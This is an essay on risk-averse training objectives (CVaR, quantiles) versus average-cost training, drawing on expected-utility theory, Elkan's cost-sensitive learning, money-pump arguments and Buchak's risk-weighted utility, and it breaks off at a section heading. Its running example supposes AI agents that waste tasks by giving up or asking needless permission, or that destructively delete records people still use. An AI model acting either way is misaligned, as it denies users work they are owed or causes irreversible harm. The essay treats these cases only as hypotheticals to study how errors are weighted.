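# Whether Training Objectives Should Be Risk-Averse Once Error Costs Are Specified

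## Average cost and worst-case cost as training objectives

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning procedure minimises as it adjusts a model. It is usually an average, so the procedure scores the model on many examples and moves towards the settings with the lowest mean score. Researchers have also developed risk-averse objectives, which give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. These are also called tail objectives, after the tail of a distribution, where the rare and extreme outcomes lie. Researchers mostly recommend them for high-stakes uses, where one rare failure can do more harm than many small ones.

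It is less clear what a tail objective adds once each kind of error has a specified cost. A destructive error can be assigned a high cost, which already raises the average.

### Loss, error cost and expected cost

A loss function assigns a penalty to what a model does with a given case. For a program that labels images, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Write ℓ(h; Z) for the loss of model h on a random case Z. In the classical setting, which Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, describe before they turn to its rivals, the goal is the model with the lowest expected loss E[ℓ(h; Z)] on cases that nobody has seen yet. Nobody knows the distribution of those future cases either. Engineers therefore put the training examples Z₁, …, Zₙ in its place and look for the model that minimises

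(1/n) · [ℓ(h; Z₁) + … + ℓ(h; Zₙ)].

Average-loss training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation, uses the average loss on the training examples in place of the expected loss on future cases. Holland and Tanabe state that this substitution assumes the training examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the future cases.

A loss of 1 for every error treats all errors alike. When some errors are much worse than others, engineers can multiply the loss on each by an error cost, a number for how bad that kind of error is relative to the others. Average-loss training then picks the model with the lowest mean cost-weighted loss, as a proxy for the lowest expected cost. Expected cost is the average error cost with each outcome weighted by its probability.

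Suppose an AI agent carries out tasks on an organisation's computers. On each task, it can do the job properly, at a cost of 0; waste the task, perhaps by giving up or asking for permission it did not need, at a cost of 1; or take a destructive action, such as deleting records that people still use, at a cost of 1,000. Whoever set these costs would accept up to 1,000 wasted tasks to prevent one destructive action.

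Training could produce either of two models. Model A wastes 2% of its tasks and acts destructively in 0.01%. Model B, which is more cautious, wastes 15% and acts destructively in 0.001%.

| Out of a million tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Done properly (cost 0) | 979,900 | 849,990 |
| Wasted (cost 1) | 20,000 | 150,000 |
| Destructive (cost 1,000) | 100 | 10 |

The expected cost per task is

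- Model A: 0.02 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12
- Model B: 0.15 × 1 + 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.15 + 0.01 = 0.16

so average-loss training, if its data reflect these rates, prefers A. In every million tasks B prevents 90 destructive actions and wastes 130,000 more tasks to do so, which comes to about 1,444 wasted tasks for each destructive action prevented. At the stated cost of 1,000 that is a bad bargain.

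Many people will still feel uneasy about A, which does ten times as much serious damage. Holland and Tanabe warn in general terms that a decision can be optimal on average but still expose its user to rare catastrophes. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Jegelka and colleagues, 2019) similarly objects that training on the average accepts occasional large losses on difficult examples in order to perform well on typical ones.

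### Quantiles and CVaR

A high quantile of the cost measures how bad outcomes get near the bad end of the distribution. The 0.99 quantile is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 0.99. It is 1 for both models. Model A's cost is 0 on 97.99% of tasks and at most 1 on 99.99%, while Model B's is 0 on 84.999% and at most 1 on 99.999%.

The quantile is therefore the same for both models, although one of them destroys things ten times as often as the other. It would still be 1 for both if a destructive action cost a million, because a quantile marks where the worst 1% of outcomes begins and doesn't measure how bad they are. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argue in *Expected Shortfall* that the quantile gives a bank the *minimum* loss on its portfolio in the worst 1% of cases, while the bank would more naturally want to know the *expected* loss in those cases.

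Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost over the worst α share of outcomes. The tail fraction α is 0.01 for the worst 1%. Finance papers usually give the complement, 1 − α, which is 0.99 in this case. Acerbi and Tasche estimate CVaR from a sample by sorting the outcomes, keeping the worst α share and taking the mean.

Applied to the agent at α = 0.01, the recipe keeps the 10,000 most costly tasks out of each million.

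- Model A: the 100 destructive actions come first and contribute 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. Wasted tasks fill the remaining 9,900 places and contribute 9,900. The total is 109,900, and dividing by 10,000 gives a CVaR of 10.99.
- Model B: the 10 destructive actions contribute 10,000 and 9,990 wasted tasks contribute 9,990. The total is 19,990, which gives a CVaR of 1.999, or about 2.0.

By this measure B wins, and by a wide margin.

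The worst 10,000 tasks include only some of each model's wasted tasks: 9,900 of A's 20,000 and 9,990 of B's 150,000. This detail matters, because a tempting shortcut is to average every outcome whose cost is at or above the quantile. For A that shortcut takes in all 20,100 tasks with a cost of 1 or more, which is 2.01% of the total instead of 1%, and it yields 5.97. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give the correct general definition, which divides a block of equally costly outcomes when the boundary of the tail falls inside it. If q is the quantile at level 1 − α and C is the cost, then

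Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst α fraction of outcomes. If C is the cost and q is its (1 − α)-quantile, then CVaR = λ · q + (1 − λ) · E[C | C > q], where λ = [P(C ≤ q) − (1 − α)] / α. When P(C ≤ q) is exactly 1 − α, λ is zero and CVaR is the mean of the costs above q.

λ is the fraction of the tail exactly at the quantile q. If q is the highest possible cost, CVaR is q. For Model A, λ = (0.9999 − 0.99) / 0.01 = 0.99, and CVaR = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, as before. For Model B, λ = 0.999, and CVaR = 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.999.

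The formula also shows why the ranking flipped. A destructive action that occurs in 0.01% of all tasks makes up 1% of the tail, so its weight is a hundred times its probability. Most of B's wasted tasks lie outside the worst 1% and don't affect the result. Even if B wasted half of its tasks, its CVaR would still be 1.999.

How much the two objectives differ depends on α. At α = 1, the "worst share" is the whole distribution, so CVaR equals the expected cost, which is 0.12 for one model and 0.16 for the other. As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the highest possible cost, which is 1,000 for both models, so they tie.

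CVaR's sensitivity to the tail also has a drawback. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that CVaR describes extreme risks well only if the extreme losses are estimated accurately. When those estimates are poor, they think it may be an advantage that the quantile doesn't depend on losses in the far tail, since estimates of the quantile are statistically more stable.

### From portfolios to machine learning

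CVaR comes from finance, where the quantile of a portfolio's loss is called value at risk, or VaR. Acerbi and Tasche reported that nearly all banks and regulators used VaR at the turn of the century, and they thought this was a serious mistake. They objected that VaR doesn't measure the size of extreme losses, and that the VaR of two portfolios held together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. A bank that uses VaR to set aside capital branch by branch may therefore hold too little overall. CVaR, which they called expected shortfall, never has this defect.

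Rockafellar and Uryasev named conditional value at risk (CVaR) in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999), published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000. They did not claim to have invented the quantity, which already had other names, including mean shortfall and tail VaR, and they acknowledged similar measures in the older literature on optimisation under uncertainty. They contributed a formula with an adjustable threshold, which lets a computer minimise CVaR without first calculating the quantile.

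They also proved that if losses are normally distributed and the investor's required average return is a binding constraint, minimising the variance, the VaR or the CVaR (at any level from 0.5 upwards) leads to the same portfolio. The agent's costs are far from normally distributed, with almost all at 0 and a handful at 1,000, so the choice of measure can matter for them. The 1999 paper assumed, for simplicity, that losses vary continuously. Its sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers losses that come in discrete steps, as the agent's do.

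Rockafellar and Uryasev expected their method to be useful outside finance, and machine learning researchers adopted it over the following two decades. Holland and Tanabe cite a 2007 paper by Hisashi Kashima as an early application, while *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) traces CVaR formulations of statistical learning back at least to Takeda and Kanamori in 2009. Some researchers minimised CVaR without calling it that. Curi and colleagues recount that the ν-support vector machine, a classification method from 2000, was found years later to be interpretable as CVaR minimisation. In 2017 Fan and colleagues proposed training on the average of the k largest losses in the data set, which is CVaR with α = k/n, but did not mention the connection. Other work has applied CVaR to reinforcement learning and to fairness between groups of people.

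Neural networks made the method harder to use. Engineers train them on small random batches of examples, and when α = 0.01 only about one example in a hundred lies in the tail and affects the next adjustment of the model. The standard formula multiplies that example's effect by a hundred, which makes training erratic. Curi and colleagues responded with a sampling scheme that first draws examples evenly and then draws the difficult ones more and more often. Sampling schemes can't add data, though, and as Mansouri stresses, only about nα of n training examples carry information about the tail. At α = 0.01, a log of a million agent tasks has only about 10,000 such examples.

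### What the extra weight is for

An investor's losses are measured in money, which doesn't settle how bad each loss would be. Losing all of one's savings may be far more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth of them. Minimising CVaR puts extra weight on large losses, which can reflect their severity in a way the amounts alone do not. Much of the machine-learning work is in a similar position. Holland and Tanabe, for instance, take the loss function as given and treat the choice between the mean and some other summary of the losses as a separate decision.

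The agent is a different case because the figure of 1,000 only states how bad a destructive action is compared with a wasted task. Average-loss training already gives each destructive action 1,000 times the weight of a wasted task. CVaR raises that weight further, and the increase needs a justification.

Anyone who would rather deploy B could also get it without a tail objective, because B has the lower expected cost too if a destructive action costs more than about 1,444. The preference for B may therefore mean that 1,000 was too low and should be corrected, or 1,000 may be right and there is some other reason to prefer B.

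Defenders of expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, reply that if the costs and probabilities are correct, the model with the lowest expected cost is better, and that a tail objective, by giving the worst outcomes extra weight, counts their badness twice. Some philosophers and economists hold instead that risk aversion is rational in itself, so a reasonable person may care how costs are spread across outcomes and give the worst ones more weight, even when every cost and probability is known. A third group defends tail objectives because the probabilities may be wrong. The 0.01% is an estimate from past data, and conditions in use may differ from those in training. Curi and colleagues observe that minimising CVaR amounts to guarding against a particular kind of change in the mix of cases.

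## The expected-utility case for training on average cost

The objection that a tail objective counts badness twice depends on what the error costs mean. In expected-utility theory, a cost of 1,000 reflects which gambles the person who set it would accept, so it already includes all of that person's caution.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions ranks options by the average of some numerical score. The preferences are over prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the person cares about. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The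 four conditions, or axioms, are:

- Completeness: for any prospects X and Y, the person finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, then for every p strictly between 0 and 1 she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that she prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to Y, and Y to qX + (1 − q)Z.

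The theorem states that for anyone who satisfies all four there is a function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that she finds X at least as good as Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · P(o under X) ≥ Σ u(o) · P(o under Y).

That function is her utility function. Under the independence axiom, each outcome contributes to this sum in proportion to its probability, so doubling the chance of a destructive action doubles its contribution, whatever the other possible outcomes are.

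According to *The Early Debates*, a history of the theory on the HET Website, a person's preferences between gambles determine the utility of each outcome, except for the choice of unit and zero point. Error costs are utilities with the sign reversed, so an engineer may choose two of them freely. In the example of the AI agent, she can set the cost of a properly done task at 0 and that of a wasted task at 1. Her preferences between gambles then determine the cost of a destructive action.

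Suppose a properly done task costs 0 and a wasted task costs 1. To set the cost of a destructive action, an engineer compares wasting a task for certain with a gamble that results in a destructive action with probability r and a properly done task otherwise. She prefers the gamble when r is tiny and the wasted task when r is large, so she is indifferent at some r in between. If that r is 1/1,000, the two options must have the same expected cost, so the destructive action costs 1,000. A more cautious engineer who is indifferent at 1/5,000 would have to set the cost at 5,000.

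### Counting the same caution twice

Suppose the first engineer now trains with CVaR at α = 0.01. The wasted task costs 1 for certain, so its CVaR is 1. In the gamble, destructive actions occur in 0.1% of cases, so they make up a tenth of the worst 1% and the CVaR is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. She has declared the two options equally good, but under her training objective the gamble is a hundred times worse. The two would be equal under that objective only if r fell to 1/100,000. For this choice, the effect is the same as if she had set the cost of a destructive action at 100,000.

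Expected-utility theorists call this double counting. Their theory allows people to be cautious about money, and rules out only further aversion to risk in the utilities themselves. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the example of someone who refuses to give up $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000. She breaks no axiom, because her refusal just means that $100 has more than a tenth of the utility of $1,000 for her (counting the utility of nothing as zero). Her aversion to risk in dollars is already part of her utilities.

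The objection therefore depends on the unit used for losses. Suppose a firm would accept a sure loss of €1 million to avoid a 5% chance of losing €10 million, perhaps because the larger loss would put it out of business. The gamble loses only €500,000 on average, so minimising the average loss in euros would lead to the wrong choice. The firm's preference implies that losing €10 million is at least twenty times as bad for it as losing €1 million. A tail objective pushes in the direction the firm wants when engineers train on euros, but they can simply minimise the average if they first convert euros into costs that reflect this ratio.

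Converting euros to costs also weights losses more precisely than the tail objective does. CVaR multiplies the weight of every loss in the tail by 1/α, however large the loss, and whether a loss falls in the tail depends on which other losses occur. The conversion bases the extra weight only on the size of the loss.

Counts of incidents aren't utilities either. If a log records one incident for each destructive action, deleting a scratch file counts the same as deleting the payroll database. A tail objective on such a log can't distinguish them. If incidents occur on less than a share α of tasks, the CVaR of the count is the incident rate divided by α, which ranks models exactly as the average does. If incidents are more common than that, CVaR is 1 for every model. The log needs a measure of severity, and once that measure matches the engineer's preferences, she can train on its average.

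### Elkan's threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked out what average cost requires when a program must choose between two labels. He puts the costs in a matrix, with a row for each possible decision and a column for each possible truth. For the AI agent, suppose a checking program looks at each action the agent proposes and either lets it go ahead or stops it:

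| | The action is harmless | The action is destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stop | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the action is destructive, given what the program can see. Write g₀ and g₁ for the costs of going ahead with a harmless and a destructive action, and s₀ and s₁ for the costs of stopping them. Stopping has the lower expected cost, or an equal one, when

(1 − p) · s₀ + p · s₁ ≤ (1 − p) · g₀ + p · g₁,

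which rearranges to (1 − p)(s₀ − g₀) ≤ p(g₁ − s₁). The two sides are equal at the threshold

p* = (s₀ − g₀) / [(s₀ − g₀) + (g₁ − s₁)].

Elkan requires both differences to be positive, so that a wrong decision always costs more than the right one for the same case. The matrix above gives p* = 1 / (1 + 999) = 0.001. The program should stop any action with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being destructive, even though nearly all the actions it stops at that threshold are harmless. The engineer was indifferent at this same probability when she set the cost, so the rule reproduces her attitude to risk without changing it.

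Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. The published costs for one widely used set of German credit data are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But a bank that refuses an applicant has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. Elkan compared two sets of four customers and found that the published costs gave a difference of 6 between them, when the bank's true difference was 8.

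The mistake does not change the decision that minimises expected cost, because the threshold depends only on differences within a column, and it is 1/6 either way. Under CVaR, the way we count costs can change the best decision. Suppose half of a bank's applicants repay and earn it 1 each, while the other half lose it 0.8 each. If we count costs in cash, refusing everyone has a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.5 and lending to everyone has a CVaR of 0.8, so refusing is better. If we count missed opportunities as costs, refusing costs 1 on each good applicant and lending costs 0.8 on each bad one, so the CVaRs are 1 and 0.8, and lending is better. Lending has the lower expected cost under both methods.

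### Where the costs enter

A learning program that ignores costs usually aims for accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved how to adjust the training data so that such a program acts on a different threshold. To make a program that works at threshold p₀ act as if it worked at p*, multiply the number of negative examples (here, harmless actions) by

[p* / (1 − p*)] · [(1 − p₀) / p₀].

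With p₀ = 0.5 and p* = 0.001 the factor is 1/999, so each destructive example counts 999 times as much as a harmless one. This puts the threshold at 0.001 because, in a group of similar cases where a share p is destructive, the destructive cases hold 999p / (999p + 1 − p) of the total weight, which is one half exactly when p = 0.001. The weight is 999 rather than 1,000 because stopping a destructive action still wastes the task. If the program can't use weights, engineers can duplicate or delete examples instead. Elkan advises keeping every example of the rare class and adjusting the number of common ones.

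After proving the formula, Elkan recommends not using it with the two families of methods he studied. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so changing the balance of the data alters only its estimate of how common each class is. In decision trees, the balance has little effect on how the tree grows, and none with one type of splitting rule. It has a large effect on pruning, and when destructive cases are rare, a standard pruning method often produces a tree that labels every case "harmless". Elkan advises training on the data as they are, skipping the pruning, smoothing the probability estimates, and applying the costs only when making the decision.

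Software now makes it easy to adjust the decision threshold after training. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a tutorial for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that the default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best one and shows how to change it. Its example uses the German credit data that Elkan had criticised.

Separating probabilities from costs lets an organisation change the costs without retraining the program. If it decides that a destructive action costs 5,000, the threshold moves to 0.0002. A known change in how common the dangerous cases are is also simple to handle. Elkan shows how to correct each probability for a new base rate, provided that the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose a program trained where 1 action in 10,000 is destructive gives a particular action a 0.0005 probability of being destructive.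 If the rate in use is 3 in 10,000, the corrected probability is about 0.0015, and the program should stop an action that it would otherwise have let through at the original threshold.

Not every system allows this last step. An AI agent that outputs only its next action gives no probability to compare with a threshold, so its engineers must either add a separate checker, as above, or build the costs into training. Elkan's evidence also predates today's large neural networks, in which the effect of weighting can fade as training continues.

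### How harmless tasks reverse a CVaR ranking

The double-counting argument shows that minimizing CVaR conflicts with the engineer's stated costs. A second argument applies even to someone who doesn't think of those costs as utilities, because it concerns whether decisions based on CVaR are consistent.

Suppose α = 0.5 and there are two ways to handle a task. Option X costs 4 for certain. Option Y costs 9 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise. The worst half of Y's outcomes consists of the 30% that cost 9 and another 20% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 0.3 × 9 / 0.5 = 5.4. X's CVaR is 4, so minimizing CVaR selects X.

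Now suppose that half of all tasks cost 0 whatever the model does, while the rest are the same task as before. X costs 4 on half of all tasks, which make up the entire worst half, so its CVaR is still 4. Y costs 9 on 15% of all tasks, so its CVaR is 0.15 × 9 / 0.5 = 2.7, which is lower than X's.

| | CVaR of X | CVaR of Y | Expected cost of X | Expected cost of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 4 | 5.4 | 4 | 2.7 |
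| Half of all tasks harmless | 4 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.35 |

This violates the independence axiom, which requires the preference between X and Y to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportion. Y has the lower expected cost in both rows.

This happens because harmless data change the effective tail fraction. If only a share s of the tasks can go wrong, and s is at least α, then CVaR at α over all the tasks equals CVaR at α/s over the tasks that can go wrong. With α = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the effective fraction is 1, so the CVaRs in the bottom row of the table match the expected costs in the top row.

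The same thing can happen with the two AI agents. At α = 0.01, on a log of a million tasks, the cautious Model B had the lower CVaR, 1.999 against 10.99. If we add eleven million routine tasks that both models do properly, the worst 1% grows to 120,000 tasks. Model A's 100 destructive actions and 20,000 wasted tasks have a total cost of 120,000, an average of 1.0. Model B's worst 1% contains its 10 destructive actions and 119,990 of its wasted tasks, with a total cost of 129,990, an average of about 1.08. Model A now has the lower CVaR, although neither model does anything differently on the original tasks.

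Engineers who know this can reduce α whenever they add routine data, but they then have to decide which tasks belong in the reference set, and CVaR doesn't determine that choice. Under average cost they don't have to make it, because adding tasks that every model does properly scales all the averages down by the same factor.

### From a reversed ranking to a money pump

A manager who plans with CVaR at α = 0.5 can reverse her plan without learning anything it didn't already provide for. For example, a fair coin might decide whether tomorrow she gets a harmless task or the real task, which she can handle by X or Y. Tonight, the plan to do Y if the real task comes up has a CVaR of 2.7, and the same plan with X has a CVaR of 4, so she plans on Y. If the real task does come up, the harmless task is no longer possible, and the CVaR is 5.4 for Y and 4 for X, so she switches to X.

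A money pump turns this kind of inconsistency into a loss. In Gustafsson's opening example, a professor choosing between three job contracts prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A dean charges him $20 for each swap to a contract he prefers, and after three swaps he has his original contract and $60 less. Gustafsson holds that the loss reveals a fault in the preferences only if the person knows the whole sequence in advance, and someone who does can often avoid this simple version by thinking ahead. He therefore builds versions that also work against people who think ahead.

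His version for independence applies to the manager. She starts with Y as her assigned method, and before the coin toss the exploiter offers to go away for a fee of 0.5, payable however the coin falls. If she declines and the real task comes up, he will let her swap Y for X at no charge. She knows she would take that swap, because 4 is less than 5.4. Declining therefore amounts to choosing the plan with X, which has a CVaR of 4. Accepting gives her Y plus the fee, which has a CVaR of 2.7 + 0.5 = 3.2, so she pays.

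She could have had the same prospect without the fee by declining both offers, so she ends up 0.5 worse off whichever way the coin falls. The example works with any fee below 1.3. A manager who minimises expected cost would decline both offers and do Y.

Gustafsson says the argument needs a person who reasons backwards from her later choices and is willing to pay some small amount for what she prefers. Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free must be irrational. The merit of a choice must depend only on what is still possible from that point on, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in any possible situation, however unlikely.

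The theorem needs a slightly stronger form of independence, which also rules out cases where mixing turns a preference into indifference. To defend that form, Gustafsson adds completeness, transitivity and the dominance principle that making one part of a prospect worse and leaving the rest alone makes the whole prospect worse. He thinks even a risk-averse person should accept this principle. CVaR violates it, because additional wasted tasks outside the tail don't change CVaR.

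Engineers can fix that defect by minimising a blend of the average and CVaR, which gives every error some weight, but the ranking of X and Y still reverses. With equal weights on the average and CVaR, X scores 4 and Y scores 4.05 on the task alone, so X ranks better. With the harmless tasks added, X scores 3 and Y about 2.03, so Y ranks better.

### Ways to resist the argument

The most common reply is that the manager should do Y because she planned to the night before. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson examines six versions of it. If she does Y while preferring X, she acts against her preference at the moment of choice, which he considers irrational. If planning changes her preferences so that she now prefers Y, she avoids the problem by giving up the preferences being criticized. If planning makes her unable to choose X, she has used an option that the original problem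 didn't include. If she values keeping to a plan for its own sake, he replies that merely having made a plan gives her no reason to follow it.

These replies are stronger against people than against trained models. Engineers fix a model's behaviour across the whole mix of tasks in advance, and the model doesn't recalculate CVaR for each task. If training on the mixed data produced Y, the model will do Y. The inability to deviate that Gustafsson finds implausible in a human planner is an ordinary feature of software. But the engineers can still be inconsistent. If they later retrain on the difficult tasks alone, with the same error costs and the same α, the objective will favour X, and they will have spent resources reversing a behaviour with no new information about the task.

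Others reject separability and hold that branches that didn't happen can still matter. Lara Buchak's theory of rational risk aversion conflicts with independence for this kind of reason, because it allows a person to care about how outcomes are spread over a whole gamble.

An organisation can also keep independence by putting the concern into the outcomes. *VNM expected utility theory* discusses a parent who is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather toss a coin. Taken at face value, her preference for the coin violates independence. The essay suggests treating "gets the car after a fair toss" as a different and slightly better outcome. An organisation might likewise consider a destructive action worse if the organisation knowingly chose the riskier model. It could then assign that action a higher cost and go back to minimising average cost.

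Gustafsson points out that there must be limits on how finely we describe outcomes, because with fine enough descriptions no choice would ever violate the axioms of expected utility theory. His rule is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

Continuity is the axiom with the weakest defence. Gustafsson's example is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the second bar. No finite cost for death can represent that preference. He can show only that she would pay a fixed amount to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which he describes as almost a money pump. Some people similarly think that no number of wasted tasks could justify any increase in the chance of an AI catastrophe.

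Yet giving up continuity doesn't lead to CVaR. *VNM expected utility theory* describes the alternative Melvin Hausner developed in 1952, in which a person compares expected values on the most important scale first and uses a lesser scale only to break ties. For the two AI agents, this means comparing the probabilities of a destructive action, which favors Model B, but CVaR with a vanishingly small α ranks the two models equal.

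### What the case assumes

The argument requires the costs to be utilities in the technical sense. A cost of 1,000 for a destructive action qualifies if the person who set it would accept one wasted task, but no more, to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of that action. If she chose the figure because it sounded large, or because restoring the data would take that many staff hours, it may understate her caution. The objection that a risk-averse objective counts her caution twice then has little force, because she didn't choose the figure to reflect it.

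The total cost must also equal the sum of the costs of the individual tasks. Ten deletions may be an annoyance if they are spread over ten years but close the organisation if they happen in one afternoon. In that case, the cost should be assigned to the whole afternoon, or to the whole period of use. The expected-utility theorist would still minimise the expected cost over that period, but the average cost per task would no longer measure it.

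The probabilities must be right as well. *VNM expected utility theory* notes that the theorem's proof assumes that the person choosing knows them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* says that expected-utility theorists often read them as degrees of belief, though the probabilities can also be objective chances. Average-loss training instead uses the frequencies in a finite log. Someone can therefore accept all four axioms and still defend a tail objective because those frequencies may be wrong.

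Finally, Elkan's advice to leave the costs until the decision assumes that the model can represent the right probabilities, especially near the threshold. A model with too little capacity must be inaccurate somewhere, and if it is trained without costs, it will tend to fit the common cases. It may then be poor at telling a probability of 0.0005 from one of 0.002, which fall on opposite sides of the 0.001 threshold. In that case, weighting the rare cases during training can produce a better model than adjusting the threshold afterwards. The expected-utility theorist can accept this, because she holds that the best model is the one with the lowest expected cost among those that training can reach, and she can use whatever weights help to find it.

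## The case that aversion to risk is rational in itself

Lara Buchak, whose theory conflicts with the independence axiom, argues that a rational person need not choose by the average, even when the costs and probabilities are exactly right. *Risk and Rationality* (Briggs 2015), a review of Buchak's 2013 book of the same name, explains where she departs from expected-utility theory. Buchak thinks that what a 10% chance of a prize adds to a gamble can depend on the rest of the gamble, because a person may reasonably care about how good and bad outcomes are spread. If she is right, an organisation could set the cost of a destructive action correctly at 1,000, know both AI agents' error rates exactly, and still deploy the cautious Model B without making a mistake.

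### The Allais preferences

The best-known evidence for this view comes from two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s.

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: "sure million" | – | 100% | – |
| First choice: "mixed" | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice: "eleven" | – | 11% | 89% |
| Second choice: "ten" | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people take the sure million in the first choice and "ten" in the second. No utilities fit both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0 and $1 million utility 1, and write v for the utility of $5 million. Preferring the sure million to "mixed" requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be below 1.1. Preferring "ten" to "eleven" requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be above 1.1.

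Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, explains the reasoning behind this pair of choices. In the first, the sure million has a far better worst outcome than the alternative, and that outweighs everything else. In the second, the worst outcome is the same for both options and almost equally likely, so one might as well try for the larger prize.

She cites a 1968 experiment in which MacCrimmon asked people to choose and then to pick the more logical of two prepared justifications. About 40% made the Allais choices, and 80% picked the Allais reasoning. In a second version, which described the options less numerically, 50% picked it. The reasoning evidently appeals to people who have time to consider it, though its appeal doesn't make it correct.

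The philosopher James Joyce instead explains the Allais pattern as a mistake, in which people treat the sure million as already theirs and then overweight its loss. Buchak agrees that this would be irrational, but responds with a small study by Oliver (2003) that used health outcomes instead of money. Fourteen of its 38 participants showed the pattern, and seven of those gave reasons for both choices. Two reasoned roughly as Buchak describes, two as Joyce describes, and three mixed the two. With so few participants, the study shows only that each explanation fits some people.

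### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities. Order a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. Expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by the chance of getting at least that far:

EU = u(x₁) + P₂ · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + Pₙ · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

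Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, passes each of these probabilities through a function r, which describes the person's attitude to risk:

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ) · [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as r(p) = p² is, improvements that are less than certain count for less, and the person is risk-averse. (Briggs attaches the labels the other way round, but the review's own example of a cautious person uses p².)

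Buchak uses r(p) = p² and v = 2. The sure million scores 1 and "mixed" scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, so the sure million is better. "Eleven" scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and "ten" scores 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, so "ten" is better. With this r, any v between 1.21 and 2.99 gives the same rankings.

The theory leaves r to the individual, just as expected-utility theory leaves utilities to the individual. It can therefore justify an organisation's preference for Model B, but it doesn't imply that other organisations ought to share that preference.

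### CVaR as a risk function

CVaR fits Buchak's formula. Let utility be cost with the sign reversed, and take

r(p) = max(0, (p − 1 + α) / α).

This function is 0 until p reaches 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. An improvement that reaches only the best 1 − α share of outcomes leaves the tail unchanged, so it gets no weight. An improvement that reaches a larger share p covers a fraction (p − 1 + α)/α of the tail, and that fraction is its weight. For option Y of the previous section, which costs 9 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, α = 0.5 gives r(0.7) = 0.4 and REU = −9 + 0.4 × 9 = −5.4, the negative of its CVaR of 5.4.

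It is less clear whether Buchak would accept this r. Briggs describes r as a continuous, increasing function from the interval [0, 1] to itself. CVaR's function is continuous and has the right range, but it is flat up to 1 − α, so it qualifies only if "increasing" permits flat stretches. Briggs also reports that Buchak counts a dominance principle among the real requirements of rationality, and CVaR breaks such a principle because it ignores extra errors outside the tail.

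Minimising CVaR also cannot produce the Allais preferences, a strict preference for both the sure million and "ten", at any tail fraction α. If α is 0.89 or less, the sure million beats "mixed", but "eleven" and "ten" tie because the worst α share of each pays nothing. If α is between 0.89 and 0.9, "eleven" beats "ten". Above 0.9, r is a straight line across all the probabilities involved, so the margin of the sure million over "mixed" equals that of "eleven" over "ten".

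A blend of the average and CVaR does better than CVaR alone. With equal weights and α = 0.01, the risk function is r(p) = p/2 + max(0, p − 0.99)/0.02, which increases everywhere. It gives the Allais pair of preferences for any v between 1.1 and 11.1. Someone who finds Buchak persuasive therefore has a reason to train on a blend, but hardly any reason to train on CVaR alone.

### Objections to the theory

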